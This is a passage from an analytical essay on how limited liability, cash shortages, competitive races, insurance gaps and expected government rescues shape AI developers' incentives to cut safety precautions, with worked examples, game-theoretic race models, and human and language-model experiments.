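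A manager can also face personal lawsuits or prison, even if the company goes bankrupt. In 2015 a US court sentenced Stewart Parnell, the former head of the bankrupt Peanut Corporation of America, to 28 years in prison over the sale of food contaminated with salmonella. Prosecutors could show that he knew about the contamination. An executive who shortens a test before anyone has found a problem is much harder to prosecute, and the fear of prosecution may discourage some managers from looking for problems.

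### Soft landings

The founders of a struggling AI start-up may have a comfortable way out. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two co-founders of the chatbot company Inflection, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, and most of its 70 staff. Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection $650 million but did not buy the company, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024). The South China Morning Post reported that about $620 million was for a licence to Inflection's models and $30 million was for Inflection to give up any legal claims over the hiring. The licence was non-exclusive, so Inflection could still use the models and license them to others.

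The South China Morning Post also reported that investors would get their money back. *Microsoft Absorbs Inflection* reports that Inflection had raised $1.3 billion the year before at a $4 billion valuation. Microsoft's payment was only half the amount raised, so it could not have repaid investors in full on its own. Inflection was also unusually well connected. Its third co-founder, Reid Hoffman, sat on Microsoft's board, according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff*.

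Google made a similar deal with Character.AI in August 2024. It hired the founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and took a non-exclusive licence to the company's technology. Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion, far above Character.AI's 2023 valuation of $1 billion.

Founders who expect such an offer have something to lose in a disaster, which should make them more careful. But the offer may still be there if a rushed model merely disappoints, because the larger company wants their skills. In the worked example, early release gave the owners $2 billion on average and caution gave them nothing. Suppose a careful developer could count on a deal worth $3 billion to its owners. If a rushed release would rule out the deal, they would do better to be careful. But if the deal would still be available after a disappointing release, and a rushed release has a 75% chance of disappointing,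 rushing is worth $2 billion plus 75% of $3 billion, or $4.25 billion. The owners would then still gamble unless the deal were worth more than $8 billion.

In these deals, a large company can pay the founders generously without any of that money going to the start-up's creditors, whereas the licence fee goes to the start-up, which must pay its creditors first. Because it is not buying the start-up, the large company usually does not take on the start-up's old lawsuits either, so it has less reason than an ordinary buyer to check how carefully the founders ran their company.

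A company whose founders leave may be weaker but still have a product to run. After its founders left, Inflection tried to shed some computing capacity and sought a partial refund from its supplier CoreWeave, Daily Maverick reported. It turned from consumers to business customers and, according to The Decoder, seemed to have dropped out of the race to build leading models, so it had fewer opportunities for a dangerous gamble. Character.AI still had a chatbot with millions of users after its founders left, and two years later it was filing for bankruptcy. Its remaining managers had less money and had to decide without the founders how much to spend on safeguards.

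### Which failure the company fears more

When a company's future profits are worth far more than its present assets and the price of the precaution, the inequality above reduces approximately to r > s, so the company takes the precaution if it lowers the chance of a ruinous accident by more than it raises the chance of running out of money. If the owners have no future profits to protect, as in the previous section's example, the survival motive disappears.

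For a developer with several years of cash, an accident is a greater threat to survival than another month of testing. For a start-up with five months of cash and no product, that month could be fatal. Timing makes the difference larger, because cash can run out within months while a damages case often takes years. The start-up's managers may reasonably expect to have failed or recovered before any judgment. Consistent with this, Ohlrogge (2023) found in *Down the Tubes* that among about 350 US companies that went bankrupt, releases of water pollutants above permitted limits rose by 50% as bankruptcy approached.

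An accident can also make a company fail financially if customers leave or investors withdraw an offer of funding, so even a start-up with little cash has a reason to test for faults that would show up soon after release. It has less reason to test for harm that would take years to appear or that nobody could trace back to its model.

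## The case that falling behind matters more than running out of money

Google and Meta are in no danger of running out of cash, but they can still lose customers, researchers and influence to a rival with a better model. Some people think this risk is enough to make a developer cut safeguards, whatever its finances.

Trout came round to this view while studying whether insurance could make AI developers more careful. In earlier work he had treated their inability to pay for a disaster as the main problem. In late 2025, he asked readers to imagine that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident. His gut feeling was that neither Musk nor Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, would act much differently.

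Trout gave reasons for this gut feeling, which would be weak evidence on its own. Investors in early 2025 valued OpenAI at about 75 times its previous year's revenue, and xAI at about 800 times, so they clearly expected the winners to earn vast sums. The valuation OpenAI sought in October 2026 was still about 36 times its expected revenue for the year. The heads of these companies also describe artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do, as a turning point for humanity. Trout argues that their behaviour depends on what they believe about the stakes, whether or not they are right.

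Trout thinks that competition still rewards safeguards that make a product better for its buyers, but that the benefits of preventing a rare catastrophe may come too late for a start-up that has promised investors rapid growth.

### How large the prize has to be

A worked example shows when Trout's guess would be right. Suppose a developer trailing a rival will be worth $400 billion if it wins the race and still be worth $40 billion if it loses. With careful testing, it has a 20% chance of winning. If it rushes, it has a 45% chance of winning, a 50% chance of losing and a 5% chance of causing a disaster that leaves it with nothing. The company is worth $112 billion on average if it tests carefully and $200 billion if it rushes, so its owners gain an average of $88 billion by rushing.

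If the law made the developer hold $80 billion in cash for victims to claim, it would lose that money in 5% of cases, an average loss of $4 billion. The owners would still gain $84 billion by rushing. The table compares this with a race in which the winner is worth only $60 billion.

| Owners' average gain from rushing | Winner worth $400 billion | Winner worth $60 billion |
|---|---|---|
| No cash requirement | $88 billion | $3 billion |
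| $20 billion in cash at risk | $87 billion | $2 billion |
| $80 billion in cash at risk | $84 billion | −$1 billion |
| No cash requirement, and losing the race bankrupts the company | $100 billion | $15 billion |

The cash requirement and the threat of bankruptcy have little effect when the prize is very large. But if the winner is worth only 50% more than the loser, an $80 billion requirement is enough to stop the gamble, and the threat of bankruptcy is the main reason to rush. Trout's argument therefore depends on the winner in AI earning far more than everyone else, and on rushing substantially improving the chance of winning. If rushing raised the chance of winning the larger prize from 20% to only 21%, the owners would gain $1.6 billion, and the $80 billion requirement would again stop them.

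The last row of the table matters because a start-up can face both threats at once. Trout points out that when a start-up stops growing, it may lose its investors and then have to close or sell to owners who want to grow faster. Its founders are likely to see falling behind as the main threat to its survival, and a lawsuit over a rare disaster as a remote one.

### A race to build AI first

This example treated the rival's behaviour as fixed, but in a real race, each developer's choice of safeguards depends on what it expects the others to do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of this problem. The model leaves out debts, lawsuits and limited liability, so any danger in it comes from the race alone.

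Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster, because no other team finishes its AI.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), suggest that enmity between governments could be about this strong. They think officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than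 lag behind an adversary.

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. The second team's AI would then work with a probability of at most about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e) on average. It therefore holds back when

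s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e)

which simplifies to

s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, the gap divided by the enmity, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. When the enmity is 1 and the gap is 0.3, the leader's safety is only 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Doubling the gap or halving the enmity cuts that chance to 40%.

In this version, the leader causes the disaster, but it takes risks only because the laggard is close enough to overtake it by taking more. A laggard with nothing to lose could therefore make a race more dangerous even if, as here, it never releases anything.

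The result changes when each team knows only its own capability. A team with capability x then chooses

s = x / (1 + e(n − 1))

where n is the number of teams, and again 1 is the maximum. Trimming its precautions gives a team a better chance of winning, but adds risk in the cases where it would have won anyway. A weak team would seldom have won anyway, so the extra risk costs it little and it cuts more. With two teams and e at 1, a team with capability 0.4 chooses safety of 0.2, and one with 0.8 chooses 0.4. The stronger team still wins, because its score is 0.4 and its rival's is 0.2.

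Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Each capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and a higher μ means that skill matters more relative to haste. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. But it also takes an extra risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss gives s = μ/(en), again capped at 1.

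Putting numbers into their formulas for two teams gives the following overall chances of disaster.

| Enmity (e) and importance of skill (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is always safest here when teams don't know how close it is, because they then have no particular reason to fear being overtaken. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know about each other or only about themselves depends on how hostile they are. More competitors usually increase the danger. With five teams, the chances in the middle row rise to 60%, 67% and 67%. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and co-authors, who found that splitting an industry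 among more companies moves resources towards speed.

Nobody can measure e or μ for the AI industry, so these percentages are not forecasts. But every team in the model takes the risk even though it treats a disaster as the worst possible outcome for itself. Unlike a judgment-proof company, which gambles because other people bear the loss, a racing team may gamble although it would share the loss, because holding back would not remove the danger if a rival went ahead. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly disputes the common belief that a large enough catastrophe would deter everyone. If the winner and the losers would suffer alike, a company would not escape the disaster by letting a rival release the system instead.

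### Taking wider bets from behind

In other contests, the player who is behind takes the bigger risk. The economists Luís Cabral and Axel Anderson have studied such contests, in which players choose between projects with predictable results and projects with unpredictable ones.

Suppose the laggard is one step behind, and each company chooses between a predictable project and an unpredictable one. Both projects bring the same progress on average, but the standard deviation of the results is half a step for the predictable project and two steps for the unpredictable one. If the results are normally distributed and the two companies' results are independent, the laggard's chances of finishing ahead are as follows.

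| | Leader chooses the predictable project | Leader chooses the unpredictable project |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard chooses the predictable project | 8% | 31% |
| Laggard chooses the unpredictable project | 31% | 36% |

Whatever the other does, the laggard does better with the unpredictable project and the leader with the predictable one, because the laggard needs something unusual to happen and the leader needs to avoid it. The laggard would even accept a project that was much worse on average. If the leader chooses the predictable project, the unpredictable one remains the laggard's better choice until it brings almost two steps less progress on average.

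A company trailing in a winner-take-all race has the same incentive as a nearly insolvent company that gambles for resurrection, because it gets nothing whether it loses narrowly or badly. The temptation to gamble is weaker if second place is still worth a good deal.

However, an unpredictable project is not necessarily dangerous. A trailing developer might bet on a new training method that could fail completely without hurting anyone. The argument applies to safeguards only when cutting them gives the developer a chance at a large gain, for example by releasing a powerful model before anyone has tested it thoroughly. A developer that is behind because its researchers had worse ideas may gain little by skipping tests.

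### How far behind the laggard is

A company one month behind its rival might catch up by skipping a month of testing, but a company three years behind could not. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) makes the size of this gap central to a model of two countries racing to use a new technology. Each country gains knowledge over time, partly by luck, and repeatedly decides whether to use the technology now or wait until it understands it better. It can also choose between a powerful version and a weaker but safer one. The powerful version gives a country a better chance of winning, but it also carries a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides.

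They found that a laggard cuts corners if it is fairly close behind and strongly hostile to the leader. If it is only moderately hostile, or too far behind to have much chance, it uses the risky technology only if it catches up. They compare laggards to runners. A runner far behind gives up, and runners who are level may not dare to cheat, but a runner slightly behind may see a short cut as the only way to win. In a hostile race, the danger can therefore fall when the laggard catches up. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite in their model, where the leader takes the most risk when the teams are level.

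Stafford and colleagues also found that making a technology safer can sometimes increase the danger, because a country may then use a more powerful version than it would otherwise have dared to. Once the technology is safe enough, further safety improvements reduce the danger.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the chance of winning. It also notes that a country that overestimates its rival may put too much effort into speed, while one that learns it is far behind may concede, which lowers the risk.

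These models concern countries, which cannot go bankrupt and whose rivalries may be more bitter than those between companies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that care only about profit. Each can develop its AI at any speed up to a maximum, and knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. When the more advanced company's AI gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster could permanently end both companies' profits. The further ahead the AI is, the higher this risk can be.

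Only the survival motive restrains these companies, and it is sometimes enough. If the risk of disaster is low, both companies race. If the risk is high, it is no longer stable for both to race, and they can settle into a pattern in which the laggard races to catch up and the leader pauses once it is too far ahead of safety knowledge. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last. Restraint is easier when the companies give more weight to distant profits. A company worried about next month's payroll gives them little weight, so a cash shortage could undermine restraint even if it did not start the race.

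Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of information. They found that companies are less likely to hold back if they can hide their progress, because a company can then build a large lead before its rival reacts. In Armstrong and colleagues' older model, each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do, so knowing about a rival can only frighten or reassure it. AI developers release models every few months and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that companies can react to their rivals fits them better.

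| Model | What the laggard does | What the leader does |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities known to all | Would cut corners if that let it win | Cuts safety when its lead is small |
| Armstrong and colleagues, each team knows only its own capability | Cuts more than a stronger team | Cuts less, but wins and so creates the risk |
| Stafford and colleagues | Cuts corners if hostile and close behind, otherwise waits | May take more risk in response |
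| Fudenberg and Koh, when the risk of disaster is high | Races to catch up | Pauses |

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about which systems are dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a laggard adds no danger until it overtakes the leader, because only the most advanced AI can cause a disaster. That assumption may be reasonable for the risk of losing control of an AI more capable than any before it, but it fits misuse poorly. If the leading model refuses to help a criminal, they can use a slightly weaker one with looser limits, so a laggard that drops its safeguards can do harm without overtaking the leader.

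### An experiment with people

The models show what calculating players would do, while *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. The researchers recruited participants online, paired them and told them that each represented a company in a technology race.

In each round, both players chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 unit each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever had moved further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

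A winner who had played Unsafe could lose everything earned in the race. The chance rose with the share of rounds in which they chose Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything. Losers didn't face this risk, even if they had played Unsafe.

The payoffs gave players a good reason to copy each other. In the 60% group, over a race of nine rounds (the average length), a player whose rival always plays Safe expects to earn 59 units by always playing Safe and about 49 by always playing Unsafe. If the rival always plays Unsafe, the player expects 5.4 units from always playing Safe and about 27 from always playing Unsafe. But two players who trust each other are still vulnerable, because a single Unsafe move puts one of them half a step ahead at a risk of only about 7%.

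The researchers registered two main predictions before collecting the data, and both failed. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play. They added the group with a 10% maximum risk after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. That group played Unsafe about 64% of the time, compared with 56% in each of the other groups. This suggests that a higher risk to the player discourages Unsafe play up to a point, although the groups took part at different times and differed in nationality.

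The result in the paper's title comes from a later, exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The researchers estimated how the odds of choosing Unsafe varied with the players' positions and previous moves. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each extra step ahead was associated with about 26% lower odds of choosing Unsafe (a coefficient of −0.296, p = 0.048). This result only just passed the usual test of significance, and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out what each person had done in the first round (−0.238, p = 0.113).

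It also changed direction after a player's own Unsafe move. Adding up the published coefficients gives the following pattern.

| Moves in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each extra step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Participant Safe, rival Unsafe | −7% |
| Participant Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

People chose Unsafe in more than half of their decisions, so most decisions followed at least one Unsafe move. In a simpler analysis that did not separate these situations, people who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

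The rival's last move was a better predictor. Players who had just chosen Safe had about 84% higher odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just played Unsafe rather than Safe (0.607, p = 0.002). Winners had also played Unsafe more often than losers, partly because Unsafe moves brought more steps, so the players who ended up behind had been more cautious on average.

The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title. When both players in a pair had just played Safe, players who were behind were more likely to take a risk. The experiment gives stronger evidence that people respond to a rival's risk-taking by taking risks themselves. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that even this is only an association, because each move depended on everything that had happened earlier in the race.

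The experiment's risk rule also makes the result hard to apply to AI companies. Playing Unsafe endangered only the player's own winnings, not the rival or the public. Real developers might take more risks than these participants because others would bear much of the harm, or fewer because they would feel responsible for it. Only winners faced the setback, so a player too far behind to catch up could play Unsafe for the extra pay at no risk. Such a player resembles the owner of an insolvent company more than someone desperate to win. The experiment therefore cannot separate the fear of losing the race from having nothing left to lose, and people who worry about races and people who worry about insolvency disagree about which of these motives matters more.

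Earlier experiments also support the general idea. Fernández Domingos and Han reviewed them, including a 2010 tournament experiment by Petra Nieken and Dirk Sliwka, and found that people often take more risks when they have little chance of winning or when the winner takes most of the prize. The effect varies with the rules of the contest and with who is competing. They cite, for example, Christos Genakos and Mario Pagliero's 2012 work on how a competitor's rank partway through a contest affects risk-taking. But few earlier experiments involved a race of several rounds in which risky moves sped up progress while the danger from them accumulated.

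### The same game played by AI models

In August 2026, researchers including Fernández Domingos and Han had language models play the same game. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) first repeated the analysis of the human data and got almost identical coefficients. They then compared people with seven AI models over the first five rounds of two-player races.

| Player | Share of Unsafe moves |
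|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The models reacted differently to falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 33% of its decisions when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. When the researchers described the company's executive as keen on risk, GPT-5-nano showed the reverse pattern, choosing Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Without that description, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time in any position.

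Pham and colleagues think the reversal probably arises because a player that keeps choosing Unsafe moves faster and so tends to be in the lead. This makes leaders look reckless even if leading has no effect on their choices. The human data have the same problem, because there too the players' earlier moves determined who was ahead.

The AI results are weak evidence of how executives would behave. The researchers tested in detail whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The description of the executive also mattered far more than position in the race. Switching from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking raised the share of Unsafe moves by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

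## How much of a disaster's cost would an AI company's owners bear?

Limited liability encourages a gamble only if the disaster could cost more than the company can pay. How much it encourages AI developers to gamble therefore depends on how rich they are and how much harm they might do.

### Who could pay $20 billion

Trout's test is whether each developer could pay $20 billion. He chose that figure because it is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. The largest policies he found, for airlines and nuclear operators, cover a few billion dollars each, and some companies hold several. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, might gain if lawmakers made developers buy insurance, but he reports that it did not fund the research.

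Using figures from mid-2025, he found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay, that most start-ups could not, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might need their investors' help. Each of the first four had assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, while Cohere's sales were running at about $100 million a year and Mistral's at about $30 million. He thought xAI was in a considerably better position than the other start-ups because it controlled a large supercomputer and was backed by Elon Musk, the world's richest person. But he warned that any start-up's finances could change quickly.

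By late 2026, Anthropic had enough cash and credit to pay seven times over, and its stock-market listing then brought in more. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports that at the end of June, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger cash reserves among non-bank companies. Anthropic's cash flow for the first half of the year was positive $3.9 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so it was not running down its reserves.

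However, Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion. About $213.8 billion of that is in deals with termination rights or with conditions still to be met, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). The remaining $680 billion or so is harder to get out of. Damages cases take years, so Anthropic might have spent much of today's cash on computing power by the time a court ordered it to pay.

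OpenAI could probably pay too, though with less to spare. It expected to spend $45 billion more cash than it took in during 2026 and $40 billion more in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). If investors have handed over all the $122 billion OpenAI raised earlier in 2026, that money alone would leave it with about $77 billion at the end of the year. A $20 billion bill would then make it run out of cash about six months sooner.

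If OpenAI couldn't pay what it owed, it would have little equipment to sell. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) reported that the company had no debt and had spent only $46 million on buildings and equipment in a quarter. *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that it had $750 billion of computing commitments through 2030.

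Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, now owns xAI and raised $75 billion in its own listing in June, so it could probably pay as well. It also rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, under a contract described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Either company can cancel the contract, so a disaster at Anthropic could cost SpaceX $15 billion a year in revenue.

Smaller developers still could not cover the disaster's cost. The $5 billion that Safe Superintelligence raised in the third quarter would cover 25% of it. Even if Mistral's sales had grown tenfold since mid-2025, they would come to only about $300 million a year.

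### Why a high valuation may not pay the victims

OpenAI sought a $1.25 trillion valuation in October 2026, more than sixty times the amount in the test. But a valuation is what investors think a company's future profits are worth. The company can turn it into cash only by selling new shares, and it might not find buyers after a disaster.

Suppose a developer has $10 billion in cash and a court orders it to pay $100 billion. It needs $90 billion from new investors, who would be buying into a company with no cash left. If its future profits are still worth $300 billion, the investors might accept 30% of the shares. If customers have left and the profits are worth only $120 billion, they would want 75%. If the profits are worth $80 billion, the whole company would be worth less than the $90 billion it needs, so the investors would refuse and the developer would go bankrupt.

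One company's accident could also make it harder for others to raise money. Trout compares AI with nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years, including those of companies not involved. If governments reacted to an AI disaster by restricting every developer's models, investors might abandon the whole industry.

In a bankruptcy, victims would have to share what was left with suppliers. Suppose Anthropic failed with $100 billion of unpledged assets and owed victims $200 billion. Its suppliers might claim another $300 billion for broken contracts, even after renting some of the equipment to other customers. As unsecured creditors, the victims and suppliers would each get 20 cents on the dollar, so the victims would receive $40 billion. Without the suppliers' claims, they would receive $100 billion.

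Some customers might also have claims. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit.

### What insurance leaves out

Developers can already buy insurance against professional mistakes, injuries, property damage and, sometimes, security failures. Trout reports that insurance brokers expect these policies to cover most of the harm AI has done so far, such as false statements by chatbots and copyright violations. The insurance may still be too small. Anthropic's did not cover the full cost of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers.

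Trout considers it almost certain, however, that existing insurance policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. These include some of the disasters that experts fear most. An insurer could refuse to pay if a model helped a hostile government attack a power grid, for example, or helped a criminal build a radioactive bomb.

Policies also limit how much the insurer pays for a single mistake. In Trout's example, a company's data breach affects 100,000 customers and leads to 50 lawsuits. If its policy has a limit of $5 million per claim, the insurer pays at most $5 million for all the lawsuits together, because they arise from the same breach. A fault in one AI model could similarly harm many customers at once.

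Many older policies don't mention AI, and courts tend to interpret unclear wording in the policyholder's favour, so a developer may have cover that its insurer never meant to provide. Insurers began to add AI exclusions in 2025. Trout cites a law firm that described their spread in May, and a November report that Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, was about to introduce exclusions for generative AI. Specialist insurers, including Trout's employer, have started to sell AI cover, but only for small and medium-sized accidents.

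Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Trout puts the surplus capital of American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, which has to back claims for everything from hurricanes to car crashes.

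The lack of insurance hurts victims when a developer cannot pay. But a rich developer without insurance would have to pay for a catastrophe itself, so it has a stronger reason to take care than if an insurer had agreed to pay regardless of the developer's conduct. Compulsory insurance, discussed in a later section, would have to help victims without making developers careless.

### When a parent company or rich owner has to pay

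Limited liability protects corporate shareholders as well as individual ones, so a parent company does not automatically owe its subsidiary's debts. In Bestfoods (1998), the US Supreme Court ruled that a parent was not liable for pollution at a subsidiary's plant just because it owned and controlled the subsidiary. The parent would be liable if it had run the plant itself.

The outcome of an AI case could depend on the same distinction. If a parent's executives decided to skip a test or bring forward a release, victims could argue that the parent itself had been careless. If the subsidiary's managers made the decision alone, victims would have to persuade a court to disregard the subsidiary's separate legal existence.

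American courts usually don't make an owner pay just because the subsidiary cannot. They look for signs of abuse, such as mixing the company's money with the owner's or using the company for fraud. In a 1966 New York case, a man hit by a taxi sued the owner of ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. The court held that splitting up the fleet was not enough to make the owner pay.

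These rules probably give Alphabet little protection. Its subsidiary Google sells the Gemini models and earns nearly all of Alphabet's revenue, so victims of a disaster caused by Gemini could claim against most of the group's wealth without suing the parent. If SpaceX's AI business is part of SpaceX itself, victims could claim against the whole company, including its rockets and satellites. If it is a separate subsidiary that makes its own decisions, they might be able to claim only what the subsidiary owns.

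Trout put Musk's fortune at about $374 billion in 2025, but victims could not claim it merely because he controls the company. He would have to pay if a court found him personally at fault, for example for ordering staff to ignore a known danger. He could also choose to rescue the company, but like any investor, he would profit from a rescue only if the company were worth more than the money it needed.

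### How the size of the harm changes the incentive

If a company's value collapses after a disaster, the lost value cannot be used to compensate the victims, but the owners still lose it, so they have a reason to prevent the disaster. Suppose a precaution would lower the chance of a disaster by one in a thousand. The table shows the most the owners would gain from the precaution on average, if they had to pay for the harm but could lose no more than the company is worth.

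| | $20 billion disaster | $200 billion disaster | $10 trillion disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company worth $5 billion | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Company worth $1 trillion | $20 million | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Company worth $3 trillion | $20 million | $200 million | $3 billion |
| Average harm prevented | $20 million | $200 million | $10 billion |

A $20 billion disaster mainly distorts the incentives of small developers. The owners of the $5 billion company would spend at most $5 million on a precaution that prevents $20 million of harm on average. The owners of the larger companies would spend up to the full $20 million, and perhaps more, because an accident would also drive away customers.

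A disaster that caused $200 billion of harm would exceed the cash and credit Anthropic had at the end of September, and what OpenAI is likely to have. It would probably bankrupt either company unless investors stepped in, and many victims could go unpaid. But if the company had been worth $1 trillion before the disaster, its owners would lose more in the bankruptcy than all the victims lost together. Limited liability therefore gives owners little reason to be careless about a disaster of this size, as long as the company's prospects remain good.

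Those prospects can worsen without an accident. If a market crash or a rival's breakthrough cut the company's value from $1 trillion to $50 billion, its owners would gain only $50 million from a precaution that prevents $200 million of harm. A developer that was careful when doing well could become much less careful as its value fell, even if it still had plenty of cash.

Owners also have less to lose once they have sold some of their shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) provided for existing shareholders to sell shares alongside the company. They would normally keep the money from those sales even if a later disaster made their remaining shares worthless.

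Even Alphabet's shares were worth only a few trillion dollars in mid-2025, so a $10 trillion disaster would distort every developer's incentives. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with nuclear power because an accident in either industry could do more harm than the whole industry could pay for. American law caps what nuclear operators owe after an accident, but the paper notes that the cap does not limit the harm.

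Some harm cannot be compensated. Anthropic tells investors in its filing that AI systems without adequate safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Compensation cannot help people who have died, and a large enough disaster might leave no courts to award it. The owners would probably die too, so limited liability would not protect them. They might still take too much risk, because they stand to gain enormous wealth if all goes well, while most of the lives at stake are other people's. Trout argues that preventing smaller catastrophes should also make existential ones less likely if the two are correlated. If so, making developers pay for disasters that people survive would also help prevent the worst ones.

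### If owners expect a government rescue

Owners may be less careful if they expect the government to help after a disaster, even if their company could pay for the damage. Economists call this effect charity hazard. Trout thinks charity hazard requires a disaster large enough to force an emergency response and an industry too important for the government to lose. He thinks the threat of AI-assisted biological attacks or infrastructure failures already meets the first condition, and that AI increasingly meets the second because US administrations of both parties have come to see it as critical to national security and the economy.

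The effect of government help on owners depends on who receives it. If the government compensates only the victims of a bankrupt developer, the owners still lose their whole stake, so they have as much reason to be careful as before. If public relief reduces the damages that a solvent developer owes, its owners bear less of the cost. A government loan or contract that keeps the developer in business protects its future profits, which weakens the survival motive.

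In an earlier example, a developer had $4 billion in assets and future profits worth $20 billion. Spending $100 million on testing cut the chance of a ruinous accident by one percentage point, which saved the owners $240 million on average. If the owners thought there was a 50% chance that the government would save their future profits after an accident, and no chance that it would save their assets, the testing would save them only $140 million on average. If they thought the chance of a rescue was 80%, the testing would save them $80 million, less than its cost, and they would skip it.

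Trout briefly examined the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and concluded that government charity was quite limited. The companies responsible relied on public emergency services and funds, even if they later repaid the money. He also points out that a disaster might lead to a regulatory crackdown instead of a bailout, and owners who expect a crackdown have more reason to be careful. A government could also rescue a developer it considered essential but wipe out the shareholders, who would then lose as much as in an ordinary bankruptcy.

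## Do companies in financial trouble cut safety in other industries?

Too few AI developers have failed to study as a group, so the best evidence comes from older industries. Banks, where the idea of gambling for resurrection began, are a poor guide because governments insure their deposits and supervise them closely. Since the 1980s, economists have compared accidents, injuries, spills and recalls at airlines, factories and mines in better and worse financial shape. Most found that safety gets somewhat worse when money is short. They have found it harder to establish whether companies gamble on purpose.

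### Lacking the money and choosing the gamble

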